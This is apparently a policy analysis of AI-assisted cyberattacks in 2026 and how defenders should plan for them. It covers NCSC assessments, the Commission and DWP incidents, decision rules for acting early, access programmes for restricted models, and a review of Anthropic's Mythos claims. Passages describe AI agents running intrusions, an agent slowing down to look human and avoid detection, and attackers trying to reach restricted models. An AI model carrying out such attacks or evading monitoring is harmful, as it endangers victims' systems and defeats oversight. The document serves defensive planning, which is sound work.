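The NCSC identified ARTEX, a free program released in July, as the framework attracting the most attention. The FBI had warned earlier in November that criminals and states were using it, and that some intruders had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

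According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the agents used common hacking tools. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. The NCSC thinks standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. It also found the activity easy to detect, though it warned that later frameworks might be stealthier.

Defenders are also most likely to notice noisy attacks, so the NCSC's findings may not describe quieter attackers. Anthropic's records contain some exceptions. The activist with the stolen keys used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, against at least four victims. A Chinese-speaking group had AI agents search network equipment for flaws, and in one month they produced more than a dozen possible zero-days. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they show that such attacks happen but not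 that they are common.

"Marked rise" could describe an increase from 5 incidents to 15 or from 500 to 1,500, and publicity about AI may have led more victims to check whether it was used. Even so, reports from several sectors are much better evidence of a trend than a single suspected attack. They show that attackers are using AI agents against poorly protected systems, but not that AI has taken over a network as well protected as AISI's Zero Energy range. A planner should therefore treat such a takeover as a separate capability with its own date of first use.

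### The European Commission and the DWP

The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October and confirmed it on 19 November, after press reports. The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said it "was done with AI tools" but did not name them. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) relays a POLITICO report that CERT-EU, the EU institutions' security team, had identified ARTEX. The attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems for more than ten days. The Commission has not explained what the AI did, and its investigation remains open.

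Less is known about the attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which took the department's online services down on 26 November. Four days later, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the "speed and nature of the activity" indicated the use of AI tools. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) notes that Burnham then said the government was "confirming" AI's role, while his office said only that the evidence suggested it. The government has not said which agency made the judgement, or whether AI assisted human hackers or carried out the attack itself.

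Canada also blamed AI-enabled tools for intrusions into its networks, but KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026) notes that neither government has published technical evidence. A planner can reasonably record AI use as likely in the Commission's case, because investigators have reportedly identified a tool. In the DWP's case, the public evidence for AI use is inferred from the attack's speed, but ordinary automated attacks are also fast.

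### Blaming AI wrongly, and missing it

People can have reasons to exaggerate AI's part in an attack. A victim may find it less embarrassing to blame advanced AI than an old password, and a security company may be selling an AI defence. The label "AI-enabled" also covers both an attacker who asked a chatbot to correct an email and one whose agents ran the whole intrusion. Famous models also attract suspicion. Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit* reports that some suspected Claude Mythos had been used in the case from May, but Google's team thought this unlikely. A planner who accepted that suspicion would have wrongly concluded that criminals had got past the restrictions on Mythos.

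AI use is also easy to miss. An attacker can use a model to plan the attack or sort through stolen files without leaving a trace on the victim's network. An agent can slow down to look human. Investigators who find a stolen password and a common hacking tool may see no reason to ask whether a person or an AI was using the tool.

### What a lack of reports is worth

How much a planner should learn from a lack of reports depends on how likely a report would have been if criminals were using the capability. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 30% chance that criminals are already using it, and a 40% chance that somebody would have reported it by now if they were. In 1,000 such situations, criminals would be using the capability in 300, and 180 of those would have produced no report. The other 700 would also have produced no report, because there would be nothing to report. Criminals would therefore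 be using the capability in 180 of the 880 situations without a report, so the planner's estimate should fall from 30% to about 20%.

If p is the original estimate and r is the chance that use would have led to a report, the new estimate is p(1 − r)/(1 − pr):

| Chance that use would have been reported | Estimate after no reports |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 0% | 30% |

The right value of r varies between capabilities. Ransomware victims know about the attack, even if they don't know that AI was involved. An eavesdropper who decrypts recorded messages leaves nothing for the victim to find, so a lack of reported code-breaking should barely change the estimate. A lack of reports is stronger evidence when a developer restricts a model and monitors its use. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the cases it disrupted between December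 2025 and August 2026. This is useful evidence about those models, but it doesn't cover misuse that Anthropic missed or similar models from other companies.

Reports also arrive late. Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign about two months after detecting it, and the Commission took four weeks, so a lack of reports about the past month is very weak evidence that there was no such use.

Planners also can't simply repeat the calculation every quarter. Four quarters without a report, each with an independent 40% chance of one, would reduce the estimate from 30% to about 5%. But if attackers are hidden because they run their own models, that could explain the lack of reports in all four quarters. Criminals may also have started using the capability during the year.

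The formula assumes that nobody reports AI use falsely. If there is instead a 5% chance of a false report when criminals are not using the capability, and a 40% chance of a true report when they are, a report raises the estimated probability of use from 30% to 77%. If the chance of a true report is only 10%, a report raises it to 46%. Poor visibility therefore makes both silence and reports less informative.

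### Signs that call for a fresh assessment

Several kinds of event should make planners revisit an assessment before anyone confirms an attack:

- A model completes a step that earlier models could not. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their cyber risk on 1 December, after the Zero Energy results.
- An open-weight model matches a restricted one at the relevant task, or the price falls far enough for a new class of attacker to afford it.
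- Somebody releases a free tool that makes the capability easy to use. ARTEX came out about two months before the NCSC began to see its marked rise.
- Attackers try to obtain a restricted model. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal operation that attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. It failed, but it had shown intent.
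- An attack fails because of a mistake that the attackers could easily correct, as may have happened with the exploit that Google found.
- Attackers who used AI only to prepare start using it inside victims' networks.
- A source of evidence dries up. If developers ban fewer accounts while incident responders see as many attacks as before, attackers may have moved to models that nobody monitors.

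## Deciding what to do before the threat appears

An assessment usually gives a probability, which planners often have to turn into a yes-or-no decision. If there is a 45% chance that capable attackers will target a water company's pump controls next year, the company must still either replace the controls or keep them. Planners do this by choosing planning assumptions, which are statements they agree to treat as true when setting defences, whether or not anyone has proved them.

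### From assessment to planning assumption

In its assessment of AI's effect on the cyber threat, the NCSC judged that there was a "realistic possibility" of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged or stayed the same. On the Probability Yardstick, that means about 40% to just under 50%. Although this is slightly less likely than not, a power company could reasonably plan as though it will happen if preparing unnecessarily would cost much less than facing those attackers unprepared.

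The consequences of being wrong should affect the planning assumption but not the probability. If an analyst raises an estimate from 45% to 80% to get a budget approved, colleagues can't weigh that threat against others. Planners should record the probability beside the assumption, because people who see only the assumption may mistake it for a finding.

A useful assumption specifies an attacker, an ability, a target and a date. For example, a company might assume that from July 2027, a gang with $10,000 and no expert can take over an unpatched office network in a day. Its engineers can then work out how quickly they must install patches and respond to alarms. "AI will transform cybersecurity" is too vague for them to do this.

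AI developers use planning assumptions too. In December 2025, OpenAI was assuming that its new models could pose a "high" risk and was training them to respond safely to harmful requests (Coulton, 2025). It also expected that criminals might be able to misuse any leading model, so it worked with other developers on a shared understanding of the threats.

### Three rules for when to act

Some planners wait to act until they see attacks. This avoids spending on threats that never arrive, and the first attacks show which methods attackers use. But if the threat does arrive, the organisation stays exposed until it finishes its repairs. In late September 2026, Martin reported no rise in attacks to match the record number of patches, so a company following this rule would have done nothing. Two months later, the NCSC announced a marked rise since September. If the company needed a month for repairs,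 it would have finished about three months after attacks began to rise. Secret attacks such as code-breaking may never be reported, in which case a company following this rule would not act at all.

Other planners act when a tested capability crosses a threshold, such as when a model takes over a protected practice network. This usually gives an earlier warning, but attackers may never adopt the capability, and the money spent preparing for it would then be wasted. The test can also miss a real threat if evaluators give the model too little computing power, or if the most capable model belongs to a company that doesn't let outsiders test it.

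A third rule is to prepare for the worst credible case, the most harmful attack that the evidence doesn't rule out. This gives the best protection if the threat arrives, but it is expensive and can divert money from more likely threats. A hospital that spends its whole security budget on stopping AI-discovered zero-days may still lose its records to an attacker with a stolen password. "Credible" needs a limit, since somebody can always imagine a worse attack. One workable limit is to include an attack only if somebody has demonstrated each of its steps, even if nobody has carried out the whole attack.

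The rule is easiest to justify when the attacker is a state. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that according to most assessments, China either already has capabilities like those of the leading American models or will develop them in slightly less than a year. A defence contractor therefore can't count on a public warning before a state attacks it.

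An organisation can use different rules for different systems. Preparing for the worst case makes sense for encryption, because replacing it takes years and nobody can take back a message an eavesdropper has recorded. For a machine that staff can disconnect in an afternoon, waiting is more reasonable, provided somebody is watching it.

### Early spending against expected loss

In an invented example, a company can spend $1 million now to divide up its network and test its backups. If criminals start using a new AI capability this year, the company will lose $1.5 million on average with these protections in place. If it instead waits for the first reported attacks, it will pay $1.5 million for hurried work and lose another $4 million on average. If criminals don't use the capability this year, the company will pay nothing by waiting.

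The company could instead spend the $1 million only when an AI model passes a certain test. In years when criminals do use the capability, the test gives a warning in time 80% of the time. In the other years, it gives a false alarm 30% of the time. The table shows the average total cost of each rule:

| Chance that criminals use the capability this year | Spend now | Spend when the test gives a warning | Wait for attacks |
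|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.15 million | $0.58 million | $0.55 million |
| 30% | $1.45 million | $1.14 million | $1.65 million |
| 60% | $1.90 million | $1.98 million | $3.30 million |

Each rule is cheapest in one row of the table. Waiting for attacks is cheapest when the probability is below about 11%, spending now is cheapest above about 54%, and acting on the test is cheapest in between. The company therefore doesn't need a precise probability. If its experts' estimates run from 20% to 50%, acting on the test is cheapest across the whole range. But these thresholds depend on how good the test is, and nobody has measured how often real AI tests give false alarms or miss threats.

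The calculation leaves out any benefit the work brings if the threat never arrives. Suppose dividing up the network and testing the backups also prevents $900,000 a year in losses from ordinary attacks. The net cost of the work is then only $100,000, and spending now becomes the cheapest rule even at 10%. Planners should do this kind of work first, because its value barely depends on the forecast. Replacing pump controls that work well can wait longer, because most of the benefit comes only if capable attackers appear.

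Even generally useful measures can cause problems. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes a warning from the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, that faster patching could disrupt firms' operations if they can't safely test changes and recover from failures. A company that wants to patch faster may therefore have to improve its testing first.

### The NCSC's advice of 1 December 2026

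The NCSC issued new advice after GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy, so it was responding to a test as well as to the attacks it had already reported. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC said that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now likely to be out of date. If an organisation decided in 2024 to tolerate an old server because few attackers had the skill to exploit it, it needs to review that decision even if the server hasn't changed.

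The NCSC's first priority is whatever an organisation exposes to the internet. Systems that don't need to be reachable from the internet should be disconnected from it, and many of the rest should move behind a corporate login system or private network. The NCSC wants organisations to patch what remains within hours and monitor it continuously for intrusions. If nobody can scan, patch or monitor an old internet-facing system, its owner should plan to replace or remove it. More generally, the NCSC recommends passkeys (logins that use a cryptographic key stored on a device instead of a password), tested backups and practice in responding to incidents.

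The NCSC acknowledges that little of this is new. It also says the Zero Energy results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that don't meet its basic standards. The advice is sound even if that judgement is too pessimistic, because a system that isn't on the internet is also safer from ordinary criminals.

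The NCSC expects comparable hacking ability to reach open-weight models during 2027, which gives organisations a rough deadline. A company that needs 18 months to replace an old system will probably miss that deadline, so it should isolate the system in the meantime.

### Planning for an attacker who is already inside

The NCSC advises owners of internet-facing systems that can't be maintained to assume that an attacker may already have compromised those systems. NCSC New Zealand advises organisations in general to assume that they will be compromised. It recommends several layers of defence, monitoring for suspicious behaviour and a good response plan.

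To apply this assumption, a planner can pick a machine, suppose that an intruder controls it, and work out what the intruder could reach, who would notice, and how long staff would need to disconnect and restore the machine. For instance, if a hospital's reception computer can connect directly to the backups, the hospital could lose both its records and the backups because of one stolen login. Blocking that connection helps however the intruder got in, so the planner doesn't have to predict which flaw an AI will find.

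The approach suits the evidence on AI particularly well. The Zero Energy runs began, in effect, with the model inside the network and nobody watching for it, so they give planners more reason to doubt unmonitored internal barriers than the barriers around the network. The NCSC thinks attacks by the latest models would probably be detectable, but detection helps only if somebody responds in time. A team that checks its alerts each morning could be several hours too late to stop an attack as fast as Astra's quickest run.

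### If-then thresholds for developers

AI developers often set their thresholds in advance. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to take specified precautions, such as stronger security or a delayed release, if a model can do a specified dangerous thing. This promise is easier to make before the developer knows which product it will delay, and outsiders can check whether the developer keeps it.

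OpenAI acted on such a threshold in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the company delayed Astra after the model reached critical hacking ability in safety testing. OpenAI then released a public version with safeguards.

A threshold that triggers work on safeguards must be low enough to leave time to finish them before they are needed. If safeguards take nine months to build, and the length of task that AI can handle doubles every 4.7 months, the developer has to start when its best model can handle tasks about 27% as long as those that make the safeguards necessary. A developer that starts only once the safeguards are needed will have to hold the model back for nine months or release it without them.

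Critics object that these thresholds measure capability rather than risk. Two equally capable models can pose very different risks if one developer monitors its customers and the other lets anyone download the model. The risk also depends on what attackers already have, since withholding a model prevents little harm if a free one does the same job. A fixed threshold doesn't reflect this or how quickly defenders are installing fixes.

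The objection is correct, but a threshold based directly on risk would be hard to use. The developer would have to estimate every term in the loss formula before release, and the choice of estimator alone can change the result tenfold. The developer can at least measure capability beforehand. A reasonable compromise is to have a capability threshold trigger a risk assessment, then choose precautions based on that assessment. The developer would still be judging its own product, which is a reason to involve outside assessors.

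### Differential access

A dangerous capability may also be useful for defence, and a developer that withholds it from everyone loses that benefit. Differential access means giving defenders a capability earlier, or more fully, than everyone else. If the capability is weak, the developer can let anyone use it and focus on helping important defenders adopt it. For a stronger one, it can check customers' identities, monitor their work and allow some to do more than others. For the most dangerous, it can give access to only a handful of organisations, or keep the model to itself and use it to test other people's defences for them.

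The developer also has to choose which defenders to favour. Those with strong security teams can use a powerful model safely, but those with the weakest security may need it most. The developer could start with companies whose work protects others. A software maker that repairs a flaw helps all its customers, including a small water company that couldn't run the model itself. Meanwhile, the water company could get a simpler tool that finds misconfigured machines but doesn't write exploits.

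OpenAI's Daybreak is a large programme of this kind. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue supports common defensive work with the company's main models, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive work. By September 2026, about 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval. OpenAI also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and other help for defenders with few resources, such as local utilities and community banks. It aims for them to use this help within six months.

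OpenAI's October blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, describes the present as a "defender's window", a period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. It calls on governments to require developers, the companies that host models, and their users to secure the systems they control. It also argues for work on older problems such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance. OpenAI sells the tools it wants defenders to adopt, so it has a commercial interest in making the need seem urgent. But the usable-flaws formula supports the blueprint's emphasis on maintenance, because finding more flaws does little to protect a company that doesn't install the fixes.

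### Who gets access, and for how long

Developers disagree about how many defenders should get access to their models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave Claude Mythos Preview to a selected group of organisations. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that OpenAI opposes restricting such systems to a small group of approved partners and prefers to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers can adapt.

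Defenders can be hard to tell from attackers. Security testers break into networks as part of their job, and an intelligence agency may defend its own country's systems while attacking another's. Daybreak's users include defence and law-enforcement organisations, some of which may have reasons to break into systems as well as protect them. Checking a customer's identity therefore doesn't show what the customer will do with the model. Strict filters don't solve the problem either, since Axios reports that many defenders have had their requests refused at high rates. The developer therefore has to monitor how approved customers use the model, and some will object because their work is secret.

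Any approval process also leaves people out. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have no employer to vouch for them, and a water company in a poor country may be unknown to the people granting approval. TechInformed reports that OpenAI's plan reaches smaller infrastructure providers through intermediaries. Small companies then don't each have to apply, but the intermediary becomes responsible for preventing misuse by organisations it may hardly know. CSIS wants public money for small businesses, local utilities and open-source projects, which need people to make repairs as well as access to a model.

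Admitting more defenders increases the chance of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each approved organisation had an independent 0.1% chance per year, a made-up rate, of letting an attacker use its account. The chance of at least one such leak in a given year would be about 5% with 50 organisations and 86% with 2,000. A stolen account is much less serious than a stolen model because the developer can close it. Even so, a large programme should assume that somebody will misuse it and limit how much harm anyone can do with one account.

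The advantage may also be brief. OpenAI argued in April 2026 that the most advanced cyber capability was unlikely to remain concentrated. RUSI's guest commentary makes a similar point, citing significant progress that China's 360 Digital Security Group had reported with its own system for finding vulnerabilities. Open-weight models have recently trailed the leading models at hacking by several months. That is long enough to repair a widely used program, but not to replace the controls at a power station. Early access is therefore most valuable for finding and fixing flaws in software that somebody still maintains.

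### Removing the skill from the model

The developer of an open-weight model can't control who uses it after release, so it may try to make the model worse at carrying out attacks. Moonshot tried this by removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, while the previous model scored 33%.

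The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. A model that fails a fifth of its tasks can still be very useful to an attacker who can try several targets. General programming skill probably explains much of the model's remaining ability, and a developer can't remove that without making the product less useful. Attackers can also train a downloaded model further on the missing material. Defenders lose the same skill when they test their own systems. The removal may slow down unskilled users, but planners should not treat a model that scores 81% as harmless.

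### The US executive order of June 2026

The US government's main response to the new models is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order, which is separate from that month's order on post-quantum encryption, places requirements on government agencies but not on AI developers.

The order gives agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies must also design a voluntary arrangement that lets developers ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government helps to choose those partners. The order rules out using these provisions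 to create a compulsory licence for new models.

The order directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that they are real, and decide which to fix first. This could reduce duplicated work and stop software makers from receiving the same report repeatedly. The order also directs the cybersecurity agency CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

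People disagreed about how long the government should have access. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14. CSIS supports a 30-day review before release, which would give testers much longer than the four days AISI had with GPT-6.2 Astra, but still not enough time to build a new range.

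Developers can decline to take part, which is the arrangement's main weakness. It also offers little protection against foreign open-weight models, whose developers have no reason to ask the NSA for an assessment. Secrecy about the tests keeps attackers from learning which skills matter most, but a bank can't plan around a secret threshold. The NSA also conducts its own hacking operations, so its interest in these models goes beyond defence.

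### The dilemma of warning

A public warning about a new capability reaches attackers as well as defenders. Even if the warning leaves out technical details, attackers learn from it that a search for the capability is likely to succeed. But without a warning, defenders will be unprepared if attackers find the capability on their own.

Whether to issue a warning depends mainly on how fast defenders can act. Suppose that without a warning, owners fix 5% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, and attacks begin after six months. About 74% of the systems are still vulnerable by then (0.95⁶). With a warning, owners fix 20% a month, but attacks begin after three months. About 51% are still vulnerable at that point (0.8³), so the warning helps even though it brings the attacks forward. If the systems are old machines that nobody can fix or isolate, the warning lets attacks begin three months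 earlier without helping defenders.

One compromise is to tell the software's maker first and the public once a fix exists. The PHP emergency showed how a leak can disrupt this plan. AI also makes it riskier to keep a flaw private for long, because another researcher or an attacker with a similar model may find it. Another compromise is to publish the warning without the details, as the US agencies did with their encryption statement of 2 December. That statement may have denied attackers useful clues, but it also left organisations guessing which algorithm to replace. Anyone who issues a warning without describing the weakness should at least tell defenders what to do, as the NSA did in its advice to operators.

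Warnings without a recommended action also lose their effect over time. The NCSC warned in November 2026 that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. A board can do more with this warning if it also learns which equipment to replace first and how long the work will take.

### Checking whether an assessment is good enough to act on

An assessment doesn't have to be certain to justify a decision, but it should meet these conditions:

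- It specifies the attacker, the target, the harm and the period.
- It describes which model the evaluators tested, with what tools and budget, and which defences were missing.
- It identifies the bottleneck in the attack and gives evidence that AI helps there.
- It gives a probability and a confidence rating, and separates evidence from assumptions.
- It compares the time until attackers have the capability with the time needed to protect the system in question.
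- It estimates the cost of acting unnecessarily and of acting too late, and shows whether the decision would change within the range of plausible estimates.
- It lists the events that would require an immediate review, such as the release of a comparable open-weight model.
- It has an expiry date. If task lengths double every 4.7 months, a year-old assessment of AI hacking describes models that could handle tasks only about a sixth as long as today's. Six months is a sensible limit for such an assessment, while one about the lifespan of pump controls can last much longer. The NCSC has already followed its assessment to 2027 with *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an NCSC assessment that looks ahead to 2028.

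## How past assessments compare with what happened

Some forecasts about AI and hacking are now old enough to compare with events. Checking them is useful because assessors may repeat their past mistakes. Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case, because Anthropic made strong claims about the model in April 2026 and many other people then examined them.

### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, on 7 April. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human help, and combined several flaws into longer attacks.

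Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic said in its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model.

The decision to restrict Mythos Preview depended on the claims that it was much better at hacking than earlier models and that unrestricted access to it could cause severe harm. Outsiders could test the first claim once they had access, but nobody could test the second because the restriction prevented the situation it described.

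### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Anthropic itself also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed that 91% were real and that 62% were as severe as the model had estimated. If the rest are similar, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 are serious flaws.

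Repairs were much slower. The projects' maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic gave three reasons: many of the reports were recent, maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. In June, Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave a wider count of 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers and 97 fixed.

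*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the most recent figures, drawn from Anthropic's public records nearly five months into the project. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. Anthropic had found 26,153 possible flaws and reported about 2,500 of them to maintainers. Its detailed ledger listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard gave 421, about 17% of the flaws reported. Maintainers had had about three months to deal with the reports from May, so how recent the reports were explains less of the delay than it did at first.

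Garrity also found that, among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. He doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings are real, because the ledger has more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. This objection is weak because those entries make up 9% of the ledger, about what we would expect if Anthropic's claim were true. But most entries are still unresolved, so that share could grow.

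Somebody had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. If other people are finding the same flaws, attackers may be too, so a long queue of unreported flaws is a risk.

The earlier formula for usable flaws assumed that every flaw a defender finds gets fixed. The open-source results show how much that assumption matters. If defenders found 90% of an attacker's flaws but maintainers fixed only 17% of those in time, a company that installed every fix would still be exposed to about 85% of the attacker's flaws. Companies that own their code can act faster, as Project Dromos also suggested. Anthropic reports that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on public sale, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

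### The sceptics' case

Some people suspected from the start that Anthropic had exaggerated. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a commentator who thought the announcement "smells overhyped", because outsiders could not evaluate the model and it was unclear what part people had played in finding the flaws. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, because they would have helped attackers, but withholding them left outsiders unable to check most of its claims.

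The best evidence for the sceptics came from curl, a widely used program for transferring data and one of the most heavily audited. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in it. One was real but minor, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model's findings were better than those of earlier tools. But several AI scanners had already searched curl, so there may have been little left to find. The startup AISLE also claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw that someone else has located may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

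Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and combined about fifteen sets of hacking tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons found the two models roughly equal because they used a weaker, early version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

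Most of these tests measure how well a model exploits known flaws, not how well it finds new ones. Epoch AI found no suitable test of a model's ability to find flaws in source code, so it counted the vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations. The number of high or critical severity was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. A better model could explain the increase, but so could more searching, since Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview. Separating the two explanations would require giving Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget to search the same code.

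Epoch AI therefore concluded that exploitation had clearly improved but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. It thought Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding them were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which were serious. Garrity's later figures suggest that the model's judgement of severity was still poor, because maintainers must have downgraded at least 40% of the flaws that both they and Claude had rated.

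Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had made a video about the dangers of Mythos, said he was "50/50" on whether its abilities had been overstated (Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*). The question is too broad for one answer. Anthropic was right about exploitation. Schneier's view that Mythos was no better at finding flaws fits the curl result but not Mozilla's, and neither comparison held the amount of searching constant. Schneier was right about the shortage of patches, which was still severe months later.

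### Claude Fable 5 and what followed

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) repeated that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). The two announcements alone don't show whether Anthropic was about to finish the safeguards when it wrote the first one or later settled for weaker ones than it had wanted.

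Nobody has publicly linked a wave of attacks to Fable 5. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the cases it disrupted up to August. When the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in November, it attributed them to known weaknesses and common tools. This is some evidence that the safeguards have worked so far. It doesn't show what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April without safeguards, so the claim that the model was too dangerous for general release remains untested.

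Anthropic also predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI clearly does, since both its Astra models have taken over AISI's hardest practice network. It is too early to judge whether many companies will, because the 12 months end in June 2027.

AISI's early judgement was narrower and has held up well. AISI called Mythos Preview a "step up" in a field that was already improving quickly, and said its tests could not show whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks. It then built a harder test to find out.

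### The NCSC's forecasts

The NCSC has published three assessments of AI and hacking that use the terms of the Probability Yardstick, so readers can compare them with events. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, judged that over the next two years AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks, mainly by improving existing methods, and that more advanced uses were "unlikely" before 2025. Both judgements fit the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* later found that AI had mainly accelerated known methods, and the first reported espionage campaign run largely by AI took place in September 2025. But nobody knows how much AI has added to the total number of attacks.

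In the same assessment, the NCSC underestimated how much AI would help with skilled work. It expected AI to give attackers little or no help in moving through a network, and expected malware and exploit development to keep relying on human expertise in the near term. But Claude did most of the tactical work in the espionage campaign, which took place within the two-year period. The NCSC did state that it was assuming no major breakthrough in AI, and advised keeping that assumption under review.

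The second assessment, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, came out in May 2025. It rated the spread of AI hacking tools to a wider range of attackers "highly likely", and this has happened. It rated the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" by 2027 and said skilled people would need to stay involved. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra could complete the Zero Energy range by itself, but the range had no active defenders, and nobody has confirmed a comparable attack by a criminal or a state.

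Even a confirmed attack would not prove the estimate wrong, because events rated "unlikely" on the yardstick should still happen about three times in ten. The NCSC gave no probability for its statement that skilled people would have to stay involved, and that statement now appears to have underestimated the pace of progress.

The May 2025 assessment also warned that "technical surprise is likely". The warning proved correct, but hardly any outcome could have contradicted it. A planner can still use it as a reason to finish important work some months before the forecast date.

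The third assessment, published in November 2026 alongside the NCSC's annual review, looks ahead to 2028. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that the review considers it "highly likely" both that the UK's critical infrastructure will suffer a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware by 2028 and that China, Russia and other states will by then routinely use AI in cyber operations. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review, says AI is "unlikely" to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, but "highly likely" to make them faster and more efficient.

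The ransomware forecast will be hard to score unless the NCSC defines "AI-powered malware". If the term covers any malicious program that a model helped to write, an attack using one may already have happened unnoticed. Investigators would have a better chance of recognising such an attack if the term covered only programs that use a model while running.

Press reports also changed the probability. The headline of ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) replaced "highly likely" with "will", while the article's text weakened it to "likely".

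Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, gave a shorter-term warning. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) quotes him on "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. "Real prospect" is not on the yardstick, but the annual review has figures to check the warning against. In the year to 31 August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. If next year's figures are about the same, Horne was too alarmed. If reports double but nationally significant incidents don't, attacks will have increased without a matching rise in serious ones.

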